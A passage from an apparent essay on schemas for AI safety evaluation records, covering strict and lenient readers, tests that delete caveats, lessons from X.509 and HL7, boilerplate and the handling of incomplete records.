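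| Suspicious transcripts | Ignores them | Asks a person to look |

The strict reader rejects the claim and should list every reason at once, so that the developer can address them together. To meet the 1 per cent limit, the released model, with internet access, would have to fail 299 independent attempts in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A person would still have to judge whether the model had recognised the test.

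The same reader could approve the record for somebody else, such as a laboratory that wants to run the preview model offline with no ability to execute code. If the laboratory's policy accepts a 10 per cent bound and up to three suspicious transcripts, nothing in the record conflicts with that plan.

### Testing readers by deleting caveats

A developer can follow every rule and still have its caveats ignored, so customers should also test their readers. The basic test is to delete a caveat and see whether the reader's decision changes.

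The starting record matters. The strict reader refuses the support service for three reasons, so deleting one of them would leave the decision unchanged and wrongly suggest that the reader had ignored that field. The tester should begin with a record that the reader approves, such as the laboratory's, and change one thing at a time:

| Change to the laboratory's record | Correct decision |
|---|---|
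| Delete the number of attempts | Refuse or ask |
| Delete the scope | Refuse or ask |
| Delete the expiry date | Refuse or ask |
| Add an unfamiliar field and list it under "must_understand" | Refuse or ask |
| Add the same field without listing it | Approve |
| Put the fields in a different order | Approve |

A lenient reader would approve all six records, including the first four, which it should refuse. A reader that refused everything would be wrong only about the last two, so the test needs the harmless changes as well as the deletions. The tester should also change values, such as setting the expiry date to last year, because a reader may check that a field exists without using its value.

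Testing a language model requires repeated runs. If the model overlooks a missing scope one time in ten, a single run probably won't show the fault. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Such tests can also expose faults in the format. *Lack of clarity in X.509* (2008), a mailing-list message about the certificate standard, reports that a colleague tested browsers with various extensions marked critical or not, and found that the browsers behaved differently. The colleague partly blamed the standard for not being specific enough. In particular, it did not seem to cover software that could interpret only part of a critical extension. Similarly, software that reads safety claims might be able to interpret "internet_access: false" but not "internet_access: approved sites only". The format should require such software to reject a claim it can only partly interpret.

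### How far anyone has tested the rules on AI

The case for using most of these rules in AI safety is an analogy with other fields, where must-understand flags, codes for missing data and expiry dates are routine. No published trial appears to show that they lead to better decisions about AI models.

Two of the rules, conditional requirements and label propagation, have some more direct evidence. In Solozobov's benchmark of agents' decision records, the rules that required complete documents rejected all 56 incomplete cases. This supports conditional requirements, although the cases were invented and concerned who had authorised an action. Siddiqui and colleagues tested label propagation on language models, using invented personal details, news articles and agents' conversations. Their labels were about security, and a caveat such as "the model may have noticed the test" could be harder to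 track through a summary than a security label.

The analogies also have limits. Certificates and health records use agreed vocabularies, and a programmer can write an exact test for whether a key may verify a certificate. AI developers have no agreed list of the conditions that affect a safety result, so a strict reader will enforce the conditions on its list and miss any others.

### Empty forms, ignored warnings and secrets

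Strict forms encourage boilerplate. Delve's form for board meetings required minutes and came with them already written, and producers could fill a safety form with "limitations: see report". Codes for missing data help a little, because an honest producer can enter "not tested" instead of inventing an answer. Banning default values would also help. Neither measure stops a producer who is willing to lie, but a false number of attempts is easier to disprove than a vague paragraph.

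Too many warnings cause a different problem. Developers of autonomous agents dislike confirmations, and only about 17 per cent of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's server, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Some warnings are also unnecessary. A tool that can both read and delete files must be labelled destructive, so a client may ask for permission even when the agent only needs to read. SamMorrowDrums proposes letting the client check the specific action with the server first. A safety reader can similarly compare the caveats with the planned use, so that the support service gets the warning about internet access and the laboratory, which doesn't need it, does not.

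Developers can fairly object to publishing prompts or transcripts that could help somebody cause harm, but they have less reason to hide the number of attempts or the tools. If they mark information as "withheld", the consumer at least knows it exists, and a gate can then require a verdict from an auditor who has seen it. The consumer still can't tell whether the developer withheld the information because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

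Producers may also leave out the critical flag. In X.509, an extension is non-critical unless the issuer marks it critical, and IETF cautions that marking extensions critical may stop systems from working together. HL7 likewise advises avoiding modifiers where possible. A developer who wants as many gates as possible to accept its record has a reason to follow this advice. The schema's designers can prevent this for known caveats by making fields such as "applies_to" critical in every record. For a new kind of caveat, the consumer still depends on the producer to set the flag.

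People who maintain strict readers also come under pressure to loosen them. In the mid-2000s, Mozilla's software rejected some certificates that Korean users needed because it did not support their critical policy extensions. On Mozilla's bug tracker, a developer proposed marking the extensions as supported and then ignoring them. The change would have taken three lines of code, and the developer admitted that it fitted neither the letter nor the spirit of the standards. A company whose gate blocks a profitable release will be tempted by similar fixes.

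### Whether to accept partial records

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what to do with an incomplete record. *Every Eval Ever* deliberately accepts such records, keeping required fields to a minimum so that it can include existing results that a stricter standard would exclude. The case for this is strong, since requiring a temperature setting would exclude most of the results in the format. Those results would still circulate in papers and on leaderboards, where software could not easily find the gaps. Without the incomplete records in the repository, researchers could not have measured how often evaluators omit their settings.

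Refusing partial records could also suppress bad news. If an outside tester sees two successes on the prohibited task but forgets to record the temperature, the finding is still important.

The argument for refusing incomplete records is that a producer has little reason to finish a record that has already been accepted. MCP made its annotations optional to keep the barrier low for server authors, and many servers still omit them. Most implementers have not adopted MCP's optional labels for the intended audience and priority of a piece of content, and the maintainers may now drop those labels. An optional field for caveats could also go unused and be dropped.

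Requiring qualifiers only for good results avoids part of the conflict, because the outsider's two successes would get into the repository. But holding good results to a stricter standard would leave the repository with too many bad ones, which would mislead anyone using it to compare developers.

Another answer is to store partial records but refuse to act on them. This works well inside one company, which controls both the database and the gate, but a public repository doesn't control its readers. Once the repository accepts a bare score of 0.0, a lenient gate can use that score, and another website can copy it without showing what was missing.

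A repository could reduce that risk by reserving the value "no_success_observed" for complete records and marking incomplete ones "score_only". Researchers would keep their data, and a gate that checked for "no_success_observed" would not find it in a bare score. Developers would then have a reason to supply the missing fields. Some might stop submitting results instead, and only a trial with real developers could show how many.
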